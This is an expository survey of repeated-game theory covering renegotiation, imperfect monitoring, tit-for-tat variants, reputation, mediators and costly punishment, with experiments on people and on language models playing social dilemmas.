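Some of these difficulties disappear if the players can pay each other. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, suppose that both players receive wealth in every round and can transfer any part of it. If they have enough wealth and are patient enough, a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium always exists. All such equilibria are approximately efficient when δ is close to 1. Patient players can sustain any efficient outcome that gives both of them more than their minmax payoffs, so requiring strong renegotiation-proofness does not determine how they divide the gains.

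A fine is not enough if Ann keeps cooperating while Bob pays her for an earlier defection. In Baliga and Evans's model, players choose their actions and payments at the same time, so Bob could defect and keep his money. He would earn 3 in each round he did this, more than he could get by paying the fine and returning to ordinary cooperation. Ann must therefore protect herself until he has paid. In their equilibria, the innocent player takes actions unfavorable to the deviator while collecting the fine.

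Baliga and Evans consider the objection that a player facing a large fine might refuse to pay because the terms seem unfair, even though paying would leave them better off. They reply that the terms may not be unfair if the player agreed to them and then broke the agreement. They also assume, as most game theorists do, that players care only about their own payoffs. The same objection applies to penance, which also depends on the wrongdoer's willingness to accept a bad outcome for a while.

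### More than two players

Farrell and Maskin say that their results extend easily to larger groups, but they doubt that their definitions are still appropriate there. With two players, renegotiation needs the consent of both. In a larger group, some members could make a new agreement without the others.

Suppose villagers share food with anyone who has a bad harvest, and threaten to end all sharing if a family refuses to contribute. The whole village would want to call off this punishment. Even if the villagers could not all agree to do so, a few families could go on sharing among themselves. The threat is therefore less credible than it would be between two people. The villagers may do better to exclude only the family that refused, although some of its neighbors might then be tempted to share with it privately.

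*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) developed a concept for situations in which players can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. A Nash equilibrium has to withstand deviations by one player at a time, but a coalition-proof agreement must also withstand joint deviations by groups whose members would keep to their own new agreement. For example, a plan by some villagers to cheat the rest of the village does not count if they would then cheat each other.

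### What people do when they can talk after a defection

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the basic objection in an experiment. Pairs of students played a two-period game that represented firms setting prices, although the instructions did not mention firms or prices. In the first period, they earned 60 each if both chose a high price, but either could earn 114 by switching to a medium price. The second period had three equilibria, which paid each player 30, 90 or 120.

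Two players who chose high prices throughout would earn 180 each. A player who undercut the other in the first period would earn 144 in total if they then played the worst equilibrium, but 204 if they played the middle one and 234 if they played the best. So only the worst equilibrium could deter undercutting. But playing it would also cost the victim 90, so if the players could talk between the periods, they should agree not to play it. The theory predicts that they will foresee this and not collude.

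The students played the game twenty times, each with a new randomly chosen partner. In the first ten games they could not communicate, and by the tenth only 4% were choosing the high price in the first period. Some groups could then chat before each game. Their use of the high price jumped, declined for several games and recovered to 72% by the end. Other groups could also chat between the two periods. They colluded more than any other group, and their collusion did not decline.

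The messages help to explain why the prediction failed. After someone cheated, players did try to talk their way out of the punishment, and sometimes succeeded. Cheats in these groups lost less money to punishment than cheats in any other groups that could communicate. But the victims also used the chat to scold the cheats, often and enthusiastically, and Cooper and Kühn suggest that this scolding was itself an effective punishment.

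Reproach fits Farrell and Maskin's conditions quite well if people dislike receiving it. It makes the cheat worse off and hardly harms the victim, who may even enjoy giving it, so the victim has no reason to negotiate it away. The experiment therefore counts against the prediction that renegotiation would destroy collusion in this game, but not necessarily against the reasoning behind it, because the prediction assumed that players cared only about the money.

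Among the groups that could chat only before the game, players who had made an explicit threat harsh enough to deter cheating were 40% less likely to cheat, and those who had received one were 26% less likely. Promising to cooperate reduced a player's own cheating by 19%, but receiving a promise had no such effect. In another version of the experiment, players could announce a punishment only by choosing from a fixed menu of messages. They often chose a punishment that was too mild, and collusion collapsed.

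*Credible communication and cooperation* reports another experiment with a two-stage game, and its results came closer to the theoretical prediction. Talking before the game did significantly less to promote cooperation when players could also talk between the stages, as one would expect if players discount early threats that they may later negotiate away. The two experiments found different overall effects of letting players talk after a defection. Such talk lets cheats ask for forgiveness but also lets their victims reproach them, and which matters more may depend on the game and on what people are able to say.

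## Punishment when actions are seen with error

When players see one another's actions exactly, a threat that deters cheating never has to be carried out, so it doesn't lower anyone's payoff. But monitoring is often imperfect. A shopkeeper may notice that sales have fallen without knowing whether a rival secretly cut prices, and someone whose friend fails to turn up to help may not know whether the friend had a good reason. With imperfect monitoring, bad signals arrive even when everyone cooperates. Players have to respond to these signals to deter cheating, so they will sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated.

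### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel with this problem. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but not what the others produce. The price also depends on demand, which varies at random, so a low price could mean either that someone overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms follow a simple plan:

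- They restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level.
- If the price falls below the trigger, they all produce the larger output of the one-round equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds. This is the price war.
- They then go back to restricting output.

A firm that overproduced would make a price war more likely, and if the war is long enough, this risk outweighs the extra profit. In equilibrium, therefore, nobody cheats, and every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they have to fight anyway, because if they excused low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, every firm would overproduce. All the firms would gain by calling off the war, so the plan is not weakly renegotiation-proof.

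We can calculate how much such wars reduce payoffs in the running example. Suppose Ann and Bob no longer see each other's actions, only a public signal that is either good or bad. The signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.4 if one of them defects. The payoff table now gives expected payoffs, and δ is 0.9. After a bad signal, both defect for some number of rounds and then cooperate again.

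| Rounds of mutual defection after a bad signal | Enough to deter defection? | Average payoff if nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.83 |
| 2 | No | 1.71 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.61 |
| All later rounds | Yes | 1.05 |

With perfect monitoring, the threat of one round of mutual defection was enough to sustain cooperation at this δ, and the players never had to carry it out. With errors, the punishment must last three rounds, and the players go through it after every ten rounds of cooperation on average. Grim trigger lowers the players' payoffs far more, because cooperation ends for good the first time it is mistaken for defection.

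More patience would not remove this cost. Let *L* be the total loss that a bad signal brings each player, measured in one-round payoffs. If defecting raises the probability of a bad signal from *p* to *q*, it is deterred only when (*q* − *p*)*L* is at least 1, the gain from defecting. But bad signals also occur with probability *p* when both cooperate, so each round of cooperation costs a player *pL* on average, which is at least *p*/(*q* − *p*). Plans that punish both players together can therefore give them at most

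2 − *p*/(*q* − *p*),

which is 1.67 in this example. The discount factor does not appear in the formula. What matters is how clearly the signal separates cheating from bad luck.

### A partnership that cannot become efficient

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows that this kind of loss can affect every equilibrium of a game. Two partners work on a project that either succeeds or fails, and neither sees how hard the other works. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success adds 1 to each partner's payoff, and an effort of *a* subtracts *ka*² from the payoff of the partner who makes it. The numbers below use *k* = 2.8, a value the paper illustrates.

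In a single round, each partner chooses an effort of 0.18 and gets 0.27 on average, because neither considers the benefit to the other. If each chose the efficient effort of 0.36, each would get 0.36 on average. But the project would still fail 29% of the time, and a failure would not show whether anyone had slacked off.

Radner and colleagues prove that in this case no equilibrium gives the partners an average of more than 0.30, however close δ is to 1. In the best equilibrium, each partner makes an effort of 0.5, so that success is certain, and if the project ever fails they return permanently to the one-round equilibrium. The partners are therefore never punished for bad luck, but the excess effort uses up much of the gain from cooperating. Even this equilibrium requires a δ of about 0.98.

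If the partners did not discount the future at all, they could sustain any efficient outcome that both prefer to the one-round equilibrium. The folk theorem without discounting is therefore a poor guide here to what players can achieve when they discount the future only slightly.

Radner and colleagues explain the difference from perfect monitoring as follows. A partner whose effort is hidden must do better after a success than after a failure. These two payoffs must average out to the target payoff, so the payoff after a success must be above it. This applies to both partners, since both efforts are hidden, but if the target were efficient, no feasible outcome could give both of them more.

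The problem disappears if only one side is hard to monitor. Suppose an employer can't see how hard a worker tries, but the worker can see exactly what the employer pays. After a good result, the employer can reward the worker at its own expense, so their combined payoff does not have to rise. Very patient players can then come as close as they like to an efficient outcome.

### Shifting payoffs instead of destroying them

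The partners could also do better if their signals helped them tell who was at fault. Suppose that Ann's neglect tends to make the work late, while Bob's tends to make it faulty. After a late delivery, they could shift some of the future gains from Ann to Bob, and after a faulty one, from Bob to Ann. Each would have a reason to work, and bad luck would not reduce their total future gains.

They can't do this if they learn only whether the project succeeded. Taking from Ann and giving to Bob after a failure would discourage Ann from slacking but encourage Bob to slack. The only way to discourage both is to make failure bad for both, and this destroys value whenever they are unlucky.

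Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, built a folk theorem on this distinction. Its central condition is that the players can choose actions from which no deviation by one player has the same effect on the probabilities of the public signals as a deviation by another. The signals do not need to prove who deviated, or even be very accurate. Under the theorem's conditions, sufficiently patient players can again sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs. Patience helps because it makes the shift in average payoffs required after any one signal small, so the players can keep making such shifts while staying close to an efficient outcome.

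The condition is easier to meet when there are many possible signals. If two players have two actions each, four signals are enough in almost every game. Two are too few, as a prisoner's dilemma from Cavounidis and colleagues shows. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect, so the players can't tell from a bad signal which of them is more likely to have defected. With the payoffs of the running example, the formula above gives 2 − 0.1/0.1 = 1, so noise halves the value of cooperation.

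The players can do slightly better by defecting at random in about 5% of rounds, which raises their average to 1.04. When both defect, the signal is nearly always bad, so cheating is riskier if the other player might be defecting too. But the players must be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which depends on the precise discount factor, so this is not a Blackwell equilibrium.

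### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Noise can also enter when players carry out their choices. Suppose Ann and Bob see each other's actions correctly but occasionally defect when they meant to cooperate. If both play tit-for-tat and Ann defects by mistake, Bob copies her defection in the next round while she copies his earlier cooperation. She then copies his defection, and they keep taking turns defecting, so each gets an average payoff of about 1 instead of 2.

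Only another mistake can end the pattern, and that mistake may lead to mutual defection instead of cooperation. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, find that in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each cell of the payoff table. In the running example, each player therefore averages (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1. This average is the same however rare mistakes are, because rarer mistakes also take longer to correct.

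Retaliating in this way is not credible either. After Bob defects once, a tit-for-tat Ann can expect 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on if she retaliates, but 2 each round if she ignores the defection. She prefers to ignore it when δ is above 1/3, and when δ is below 1/3 the threat does not deter Bob. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the running example only when δ is exactly 1/3.

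Under generous tit-for-tat, a player always cooperates after the other cooperates and sometimes cooperates after the other defects, which ends the echo by chance. If the probability of forgiving is 1/3, a mistake leads to two further defections on average before cooperation resumes. But a player who forgives too often can be exploited. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round if the other retaliates. If the other forgives with probability *g*, defection is unprofitable when 3δ(1 − *g*) ≥ 1, so at δ = 0.9 the players can forgive at most 63% of defections.

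Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, ends the echo by keeping track of who is to blame. A player who defects without provocation loses their good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing may defect against someone in bad standing without losing their own. After Ann defects by mistake, she cooperates for one round while Bob defects, and then both cooperate.

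Under another strategy, Pavlov, a player cooperates only if both players chose the same action in the previous round. After a mistake, two Pavlov players both defect once and then both cooperate.

| Strategy of both players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Ann defects by mistake | Bob defects | Ann defects | Bob defects |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Ann defects by mistake | Bob defects | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
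| Pavlov | Ann defects by mistake | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations in which new strategies appeared at random and more successful ones spread. The strategies could depend on the previous round's actions and on the players' standing, and players sometimes made mistakes in carrying them out. Of 100 runs that began with everyone defecting and had a high temptation to defect, 79 ended with contrite tit-for-tat or closely related strategies.

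But contrition works only if the players agree about who is at fault. Suppose Bob cooperates and Ann wrongly thinks that he defected. She retaliates, believing that she is in good standing. Bob sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. Each considers the other guilty, so they take turns retaliating, as two tit-for-tat players would. Generous players and Pavlov players recover from both mistakes and misperceptions, because neither strategy depends on deciding who is at fault. Pavlov's weakness is that it cooperates in every other round against someone who always defects.

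### Leniency and forgiveness in an experiment

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people deal with such mistakes. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of anonymous partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main versions, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players knew when their own choice had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's actual action, not the one the partner had intended.

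Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. When the benefit was 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds. In the other three versions, cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. (These figures and those below come from each participant's last four games, when they had some experience.)

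The researchers measured two kinds of restraint. Players were lenient if they kept cooperating after their partner's first defection, and forgiving if they stopped cooperating in response to a defection but later tried cooperating again. The researchers also ran the version with the 8-point benefit at lower error rates to see whether noise mattered.

| Probability that a choice was reversed | Rounds with cooperation | Lenient responses | Forgiving responses |
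|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident, and many later gave that possibility as their reason. Their reasoning was sensible. Suppose that a quarter of partners always try to defect, the rest always try to cooperate, and 1/8 of choices are reversed. There is then only a 30% chance that a partner who defects in the first round was trying to cooperate, but about a 95% chance if the partner cooperates twice before defecting.

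Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used by comparing their choices with 20 candidate strategies. With the 8-point benefit and the highest error rate, only 7% of players seemed to use tit-for-tat, and none used Pavlov, although mutual Pavlov was an equilibrium. The most common cooperative strategy, at 20%, was to defect only after two defections in a row. It was also the most profitable strategy in use, with an expected 29.7 points per game, compared with 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for always defecting.

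Even so, about 23% of these players seemed to defect all the time. Many of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it earned more. Someone who defected every other round could also exploit the lenient strategy without ever being punished, but hardly anyone tried this. The players were therefore not in equilibrium, but those who were slow to retaliate did well against the people they met. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

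### When each player sees something different

In a Green–Porter cartel, all firms see the same price and start the price war together. With private monitoring, players see different signals and may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller 2017) gives the example of a cartel in which each firm sees only its own sales, an imperfect signal of its rivals' secret discounts.

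Ordinary threats can then fail. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will cooperate, and then gets a bad signal about her. He concludes that the signal is wrong. Ann has not seen it and expects him to keep cooperating, so retaliating would only start a cycle of punishment. He does better to ignore the signal, but if he ignores bad signals, Ann can defect without being punished.

One solution is to make the players indifferent. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other has privately seen, so nobody needs to guess. Generous tit-for-tat can do this in the running example. If each player misreads the other's action with probability *e*, a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when

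3δ(1 − 2*e*)(1 − *g*) = 1.

With δ = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, each player must forgive about 59% of apparent defections. Both are then willing to follow the strategy after any history, and their payoffs average 1.94, which is close to full efficiency.

Heller objects that such equilibria would not last in a population whose members occasionally try something else. In this example, a newcomer who always defects does exactly as well against the generous players as they do against each other. But against another newcomer, always defecting is better than being generous. The newcomers therefore earn more on average and take over. Heller proves that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it just repeats one-round equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria that do more than this fail even a much weaker test of stability.

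By the formula above, players with more accurate signals should retaliate less often. But Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which people retaliated more severely when their signals were more accurate.

Cooperation can be stable under private monitoring if the players' signals are closely correlated, or if the players can tell each other after every round what they have seen. Heller considers it an open question whether any cooperation can be stable when signals are independent and players cannot communicate. The answer matters for antitrust law because it would indicate whether a cartel whose members receive independent signals could survive without them talking to each other.

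### Testing before punishing

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, start from the practice of auditors and anti-doping agencies, which collect evidence over time and impose sanctions only when innocent behavior has become an unlikely explanation. In their model, the players agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. They see the actions but not the probabilities behind them, so a single action rarely proves that someone has cheated. They run a statistical test on each player's record, and if anyone fails, they all return permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game.

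Suppose Ann's agreed rate of defection is 10%, and Bob suspects that it is higher. He keeps a score that starts at 1. Before each round, he estimates her defection rate from her past actions. After the round, he divides the probability of her action under that estimate by its probability under the agreement, and multiplies the score by the result. If she really defects 30% of the time, his estimate settles near 30%. Each defection then triples the score and each cooperation lowers it by about a fifth, so on average it grows.

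If Ann keeps to the agreement, the score behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. If Ann and Bob each punish when the other's score reaches 40, the chance that either of them punishes an innocent player is at most 5%, even over infinitely many rounds.

This version of the test detects any sizeable deviation in a finite time on average, though smaller deviations can take much longer to detect. A cheat profits until detected, so slower tests require more patient players. If the players are patient enough, the strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, with payoffs close to any feasible target that is at least as good for everyone as the one-round equilibrium. However, the guarantee covers only cheats who choose one set of probabilities and stick to it. A player with a long clean record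 could start cheating and go undetected for a long time, because the old evidence would count in their favor.

Capitaine and colleagues therefore offer a second version that divides the game into blocks of equal length. At the end of each block, the players compare how often each action occurred with how often it should have, and then discard these counts. Nobody can carry credit into the next block, so this version deters every kind of deviation apart from those that gain very little. It is also approximately subgame-perfect, except after some unlikely histories.

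But each new block brings another chance of a false alarm. Unlike a price war, this punishment is permanent, so a single false alarm ends cooperation. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per block, innocent players have only a 37% chance of still cooperating after 100 blocks. Longer blocks make false alarms rarer but give a cheater more time before the next test.

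## Must an agent that seeks efficient outcomes be willing to punish?

Punishment can destroy value, and when players make mistakes it can fall on people who have done nothing wrong. An agent that wants efficient outcomes therefore has a reason to avoid it. The argument that such an agent must be willing to punish anyway has four premises:

1. The agent wants efficient play to last.
2. This play tempts the agent's partner, who could earn more in some round by deviating.
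3. The partner pursues only its own payoff.
4. Nobody except the agent will make the partner worse off for deviating.

If all four premises are true, the agent's response to a deviation must lower the partner's continuation payoff by at least the amount the incentive inequality requires. This counts as punishment in the theory's broad sense, even if the agent only stops cooperating for a round. But each premise fails in some situations. In games of common interest, for example, the partner has no temptation to deviate, so the agent has nothing to deter.

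### Cooperating whatever happens

In the running example, two players who always cooperate reach an efficient outcome without threats, but only because neither takes advantage of the other. If Ann always cooperates and Bob maximizes his own payoff, he defects in every round and she gets −1 each time.

This outcome is unfair but still Pareto-efficient. If Ann always cooperates, the outcome is Pareto-efficient whatever Bob does. An agent that wanted only Pareto efficiency could therefore achieve it by letting everyone exploit it. For the argument to work, the agent must want something more, such as an outcome that benefits both players or one with the largest total payoff. The players get a total of 4 per round if both cooperate, but only 2 if one exploits the other.

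Suppose Ann cares about this total, and Bob will defect until she punishes him. Punishing him with one round of mutual defection produces a total of 0 in that round. If Bob cooperates from then on, the discounted average total is 4δ. When δ is above 1/2, this is better than the 2 per round they get if Ann keeps cooperating while Bob defects. If nothing will change his behavior, punishing him only lowers the total from 2 to 0. An agent like Ann should therefore punish only when it expects punishment to improve later play.

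Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, observed how self-interested partners affect generous ones. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. Contributions in this game are multiplied and shared equally among the players, but each player earns the most in a single round by contributing nothing. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasons at length before it answers. In the first round, GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%.

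In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. But all-o1 groups averaged only 740 points, while all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, so it was not an unconditional cooperator. By the end, groups with two of each model cooperated less than half the time.

### Partners who care about the agent

Suppose Bob gives Ann's payoff a weight of *a* relative to his own. If she cooperates, he values mutual cooperation at 2 + 2*a* and defecting at 3 − *a*. He prefers to cooperate when *a* is above 1/3, so Ann doesn't need to deter him. A smaller weight still makes him easier to deter. With *a* = 0.2, his gain from defecting falls from 1 to 0.4, and grim trigger deters him whenever δ is above 1/7, instead of 1/3.

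However, an agent seldom knows how much its partner cares, and in a group a few selfish players can make the rest stop cooperating. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve experiments in which people first contributed 40% to 60% of their money on average. By the last round, 73% contributed nothing.

Fehr and Gächter believe that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. They describe a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating. If the players can fine each other, even a fair-minded minority can enforce full cooperation.

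### Contracts, mediators and programs

The agent doesn't have to make threats if somebody else enforces the agreement. A contract can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single round. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that if only one of them defects, the defector must pay the cooperator 2. The defector then gets 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 1 instead of −1. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, as it would be with any payment above 1.

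A mediator is a third party to whom players can delegate their choice of action. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but will defect for anyone who delegates alone. If Ann delegates, Bob gets 2 by delegating too and at most 0 by acting for himself. If she doesn't delegate, he does at least as well by delegating as by acting for himself, because the mediator will defect for him.

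Players can also submit computer programs that read each other's code before choosing an action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs that neither player would want to replace. In a simple example, both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This is fragile because two such programs that differ by a single space would both defect.

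A more robust program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. Two such programs cooperate with each other, after 20 nested runs on average. A program that always defects would get an average of only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 against it.

All these arrangements still include a response to defection, but the partner no longer has to choose it after the fact.

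| Arrangement | Consequence of defecting | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | The partner defects in later rounds | The partner |
| Contract | The defector pays the partner | Whoever enforces the contract |
| Mediator | The mediator defects for the partner in the same round | The mediator |
| Programs that read code | The partner's program defects in the same round | The program |

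An agent that rejected all conditional responses could not use these arrangements either, because it would have to sign the contract, delegate to the mediator or submit the program. The arrangements also do not guarantee an efficient outcome. A folk theorem for program equilibrium covers the same feasible and individually rational payoffs as the theorems for repeated games, and these can include inefficient ones.

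### How well the mechanisms work with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. It told each model to maximize its own points and had every combination of models play together. Without any mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected.

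The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players continued to another round with probability 0.8 and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners after every round but saw information about each new partner's past. For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them.

The scores below are scaled so that universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 1. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

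| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with the partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Changing partners, with earlier partners' records as well | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, but that constant defection also remains an equilibrium under each. The differences in the table therefore depend on how well the models used the mechanisms. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even when the group had chosen a good mediator. A well-designed contract is easier to use because it can make cooperation the best action whatever the others do.

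Selection mostly removed the players that handled a mechanism badly. Repetition then did almost as well as contracts, even without third-party enforcement. Contracts had the largest advantage over repetition in mixed populations, where some players did not respond sensibly to incentives.

The models cooperated much less when partners changed. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in their previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Punishing a bad record deters defection only if a good record brings better treatment, and these models rewarded good behavior too little.

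### Enforcement by future partners

People who trade with strangers often rely on reputation, so someone who cheats today suffers in later dealings with others. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, model a large population whose members meet new partners each time and see a small sample of each partner's past actions. A few members follow fixed strategies even when these don't maximize their payoffs.

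In the main model, the result depends on whether players gain more by defecting against a cooperator or against a defector. If they gain more against a cooperator, only constant defection is stable. A bad record then protects a player, because partners who expect a defection gain less by defecting themselves. If they gain more against a defector, cooperation can last if players see at least two of a partner's past actions. All players cooperate with a partner who shows no defections, some defect against one who shows a single defection, and all defect against one who shows two or more. The running example lies exactly on the boundary, since defecting gains 1 in either case.

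Members of such a population must be ready to defect against strangers with bad records, though victims don't need to retaliate. Tewolde and colleagues describe players who always cooperate as second-order free riders, because they benefit from this deterrence but leave the punishing to others.

Heller and Mohlin also find that cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if players see only how a partner treated people who cooperated. Punishing a defector then does not harm the punisher's record.

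### Leaving a partner

An agent may also respond to a defection by leaving. If Bob would then spend a round alone, earning 0, before finding a new partner, leaving him lowers his payoff as much as a round of mutual defection would. But if he can find a new partner at once, and nobody knows what he did, he loses nothing. He could defect against one grim-trigger player after another and earn 3 in every round.

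Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study this problem in anonymous populations, such as trading bots that can conceal their identities. No punishment within a relationship can be harsher than leaving, because the punished agent could always leave instead. Their solution is to lower the payoffs at the start of every relationship, a period they call hazing.

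In the running example, all new partners could defect for one round and then cooperate. A player who later defects gets 3 once and then has to start again with someone else, for an average payoff of 3(1 − δ) + 2δ². This is no better than continuing to get 2 when δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, starting a relationship is worth 1.8 instead of 2, so the deterrent lowers everyone's payoff even if nobody ever cheats. Any new pair would gain by cooperating immediately, but if every pair did so, serial defection would again be better than cooperating.

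When the temptation to defect is larger, players may need to build up to full cooperation in several steps. In one of Berker and Conitzer's examples, two players can get 4 each by defecting, 5 each by cooperating a little or 8 each by cooperating fully. A player who defects against full cooperation gets 14, a gain of 6. If each new relationship starts with one round at 4, a player who starts over loses only 4 compared with getting 8, so patient players would keep defecting and moving on. Adding a round at 5 raises the loss to 7, which is enough to deter them.

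Berker and Conitzer show that finding the opening that sacrifices the least payoff while still deterring defection is computationally hard in general, though their algorithms work well in practice. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, extend the model to players with different roles. They find that this opening must sometimes lower one player's payoff more than the other's, even in a symmetric game. They also cite experiments in which most learning agents came to leave partners who defected against them, a rule known as Out-for-Tat.

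### How much punishment is enough

In the running example with δ = 0.9, Ann can deter Bob by withdrawing her cooperation for one round, provided he is sure she will do it.

Bob's decision depends on what he expects Ann to do, so she could in principle deter him by bluffing. But suppose he thinks she might cooperate unconditionally, and that one defection would reveal whether she does. If she does, he can keep defecting and earn 3 in every round, 1 more than under mutual cooperation. If she responds with one round of mutual defection before they return to cooperation, he averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.92, a loss of only 0.08. Testing her is worthwhile if he puts the chance that she never responds above 0.08/1.08, or about 7%.

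| Ann's response, if she does respond | Bob's loss from testing her | Doubt at which testing becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection | 0.08 | 7% |
| One round of penance | 0.17 | 15% |
| Three rounds of mutual defection | 0.39 | 28% |
| Permanent mutual defection | 1.70 | 63% |

Harsher punishments can deter defection even when other players doubt they will be carried out, but they also do more damage when a player defects by accident. An agent that makes its policy clear leaves less doubt, so it can use a milder punishment. Other players may test an agent known for endless patience by defecting, even if it would in fact punish them.

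### Fines and withdrawn cooperation

Withdrawing cooperation works less well in groups. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each member. If Ann responded to one free rider by withholding her 20 tokens, the other three would each lose 8 tokens, including the two who had done nothing wrong.

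The researchers compared this game with a version in which players saw one another's contributions and could pay to fine each other. Cutting someone's earnings for the round by 10% cost 1 token, by 30% cost 4 and by 100% cost 30. All 112 participants knew that each version would last ten rounds. Selfish players would therefore never have paid to fine anyone, so the option should have made no difference.

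| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

People fined low contributors heavily, even when the groups changed every round. In fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average lost about 68% of that round's earnings.

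Higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings, because a fine costs both the person who imposes it and the person who receives it. Each contributed token added 0.6 tokens to the group's total. In fixed groups, the rise in contributions from 7.5 to 17.0 tokens was worth 5.7 tokens per person per round, so the groups earned more only if fines cost less than that.

Experiments with pairs give less support to fines. In "Winners Don't Punish", Anna Dreber and colleagues found that players who did not use costly punishment in repeated games earned more than those who did. This does not prove that punishing lowered anyone's earnings, since players with uncooperative partners may have both earned less and punished more.

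*When Punishment Pays* raises another objection, that we can learn little about larger groups from the study. Two players can already sustain cooperation with strategies such as tit-for-tat, so a fine adds an unnecessary cost. In a group, players can use fines to single out the free rider. Players in the study also had to choose between cooperating and punishing, whereas in most experiments on fines they decide whether to punish after seeing what everyone contributed.

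*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) reports similar results in pairs where one player could punish more strongly than the other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them brought no further benefit and sometimes made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* suggests that costly punishment can benefit the punisher by building a reputation, when future opponents can find out about recent punishments.

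### Costly punishment by language models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted an experiment of this kind for groups of seven copies of the same language model. In each of 15 rounds, the models chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments, and then how many of 20 tokens to contribute. A member could spend 1 token to raise another member's total by 1 or lower it by 3. A reward therefore leaves the members' combined total unchanged, while a punishment reduces it by 4.

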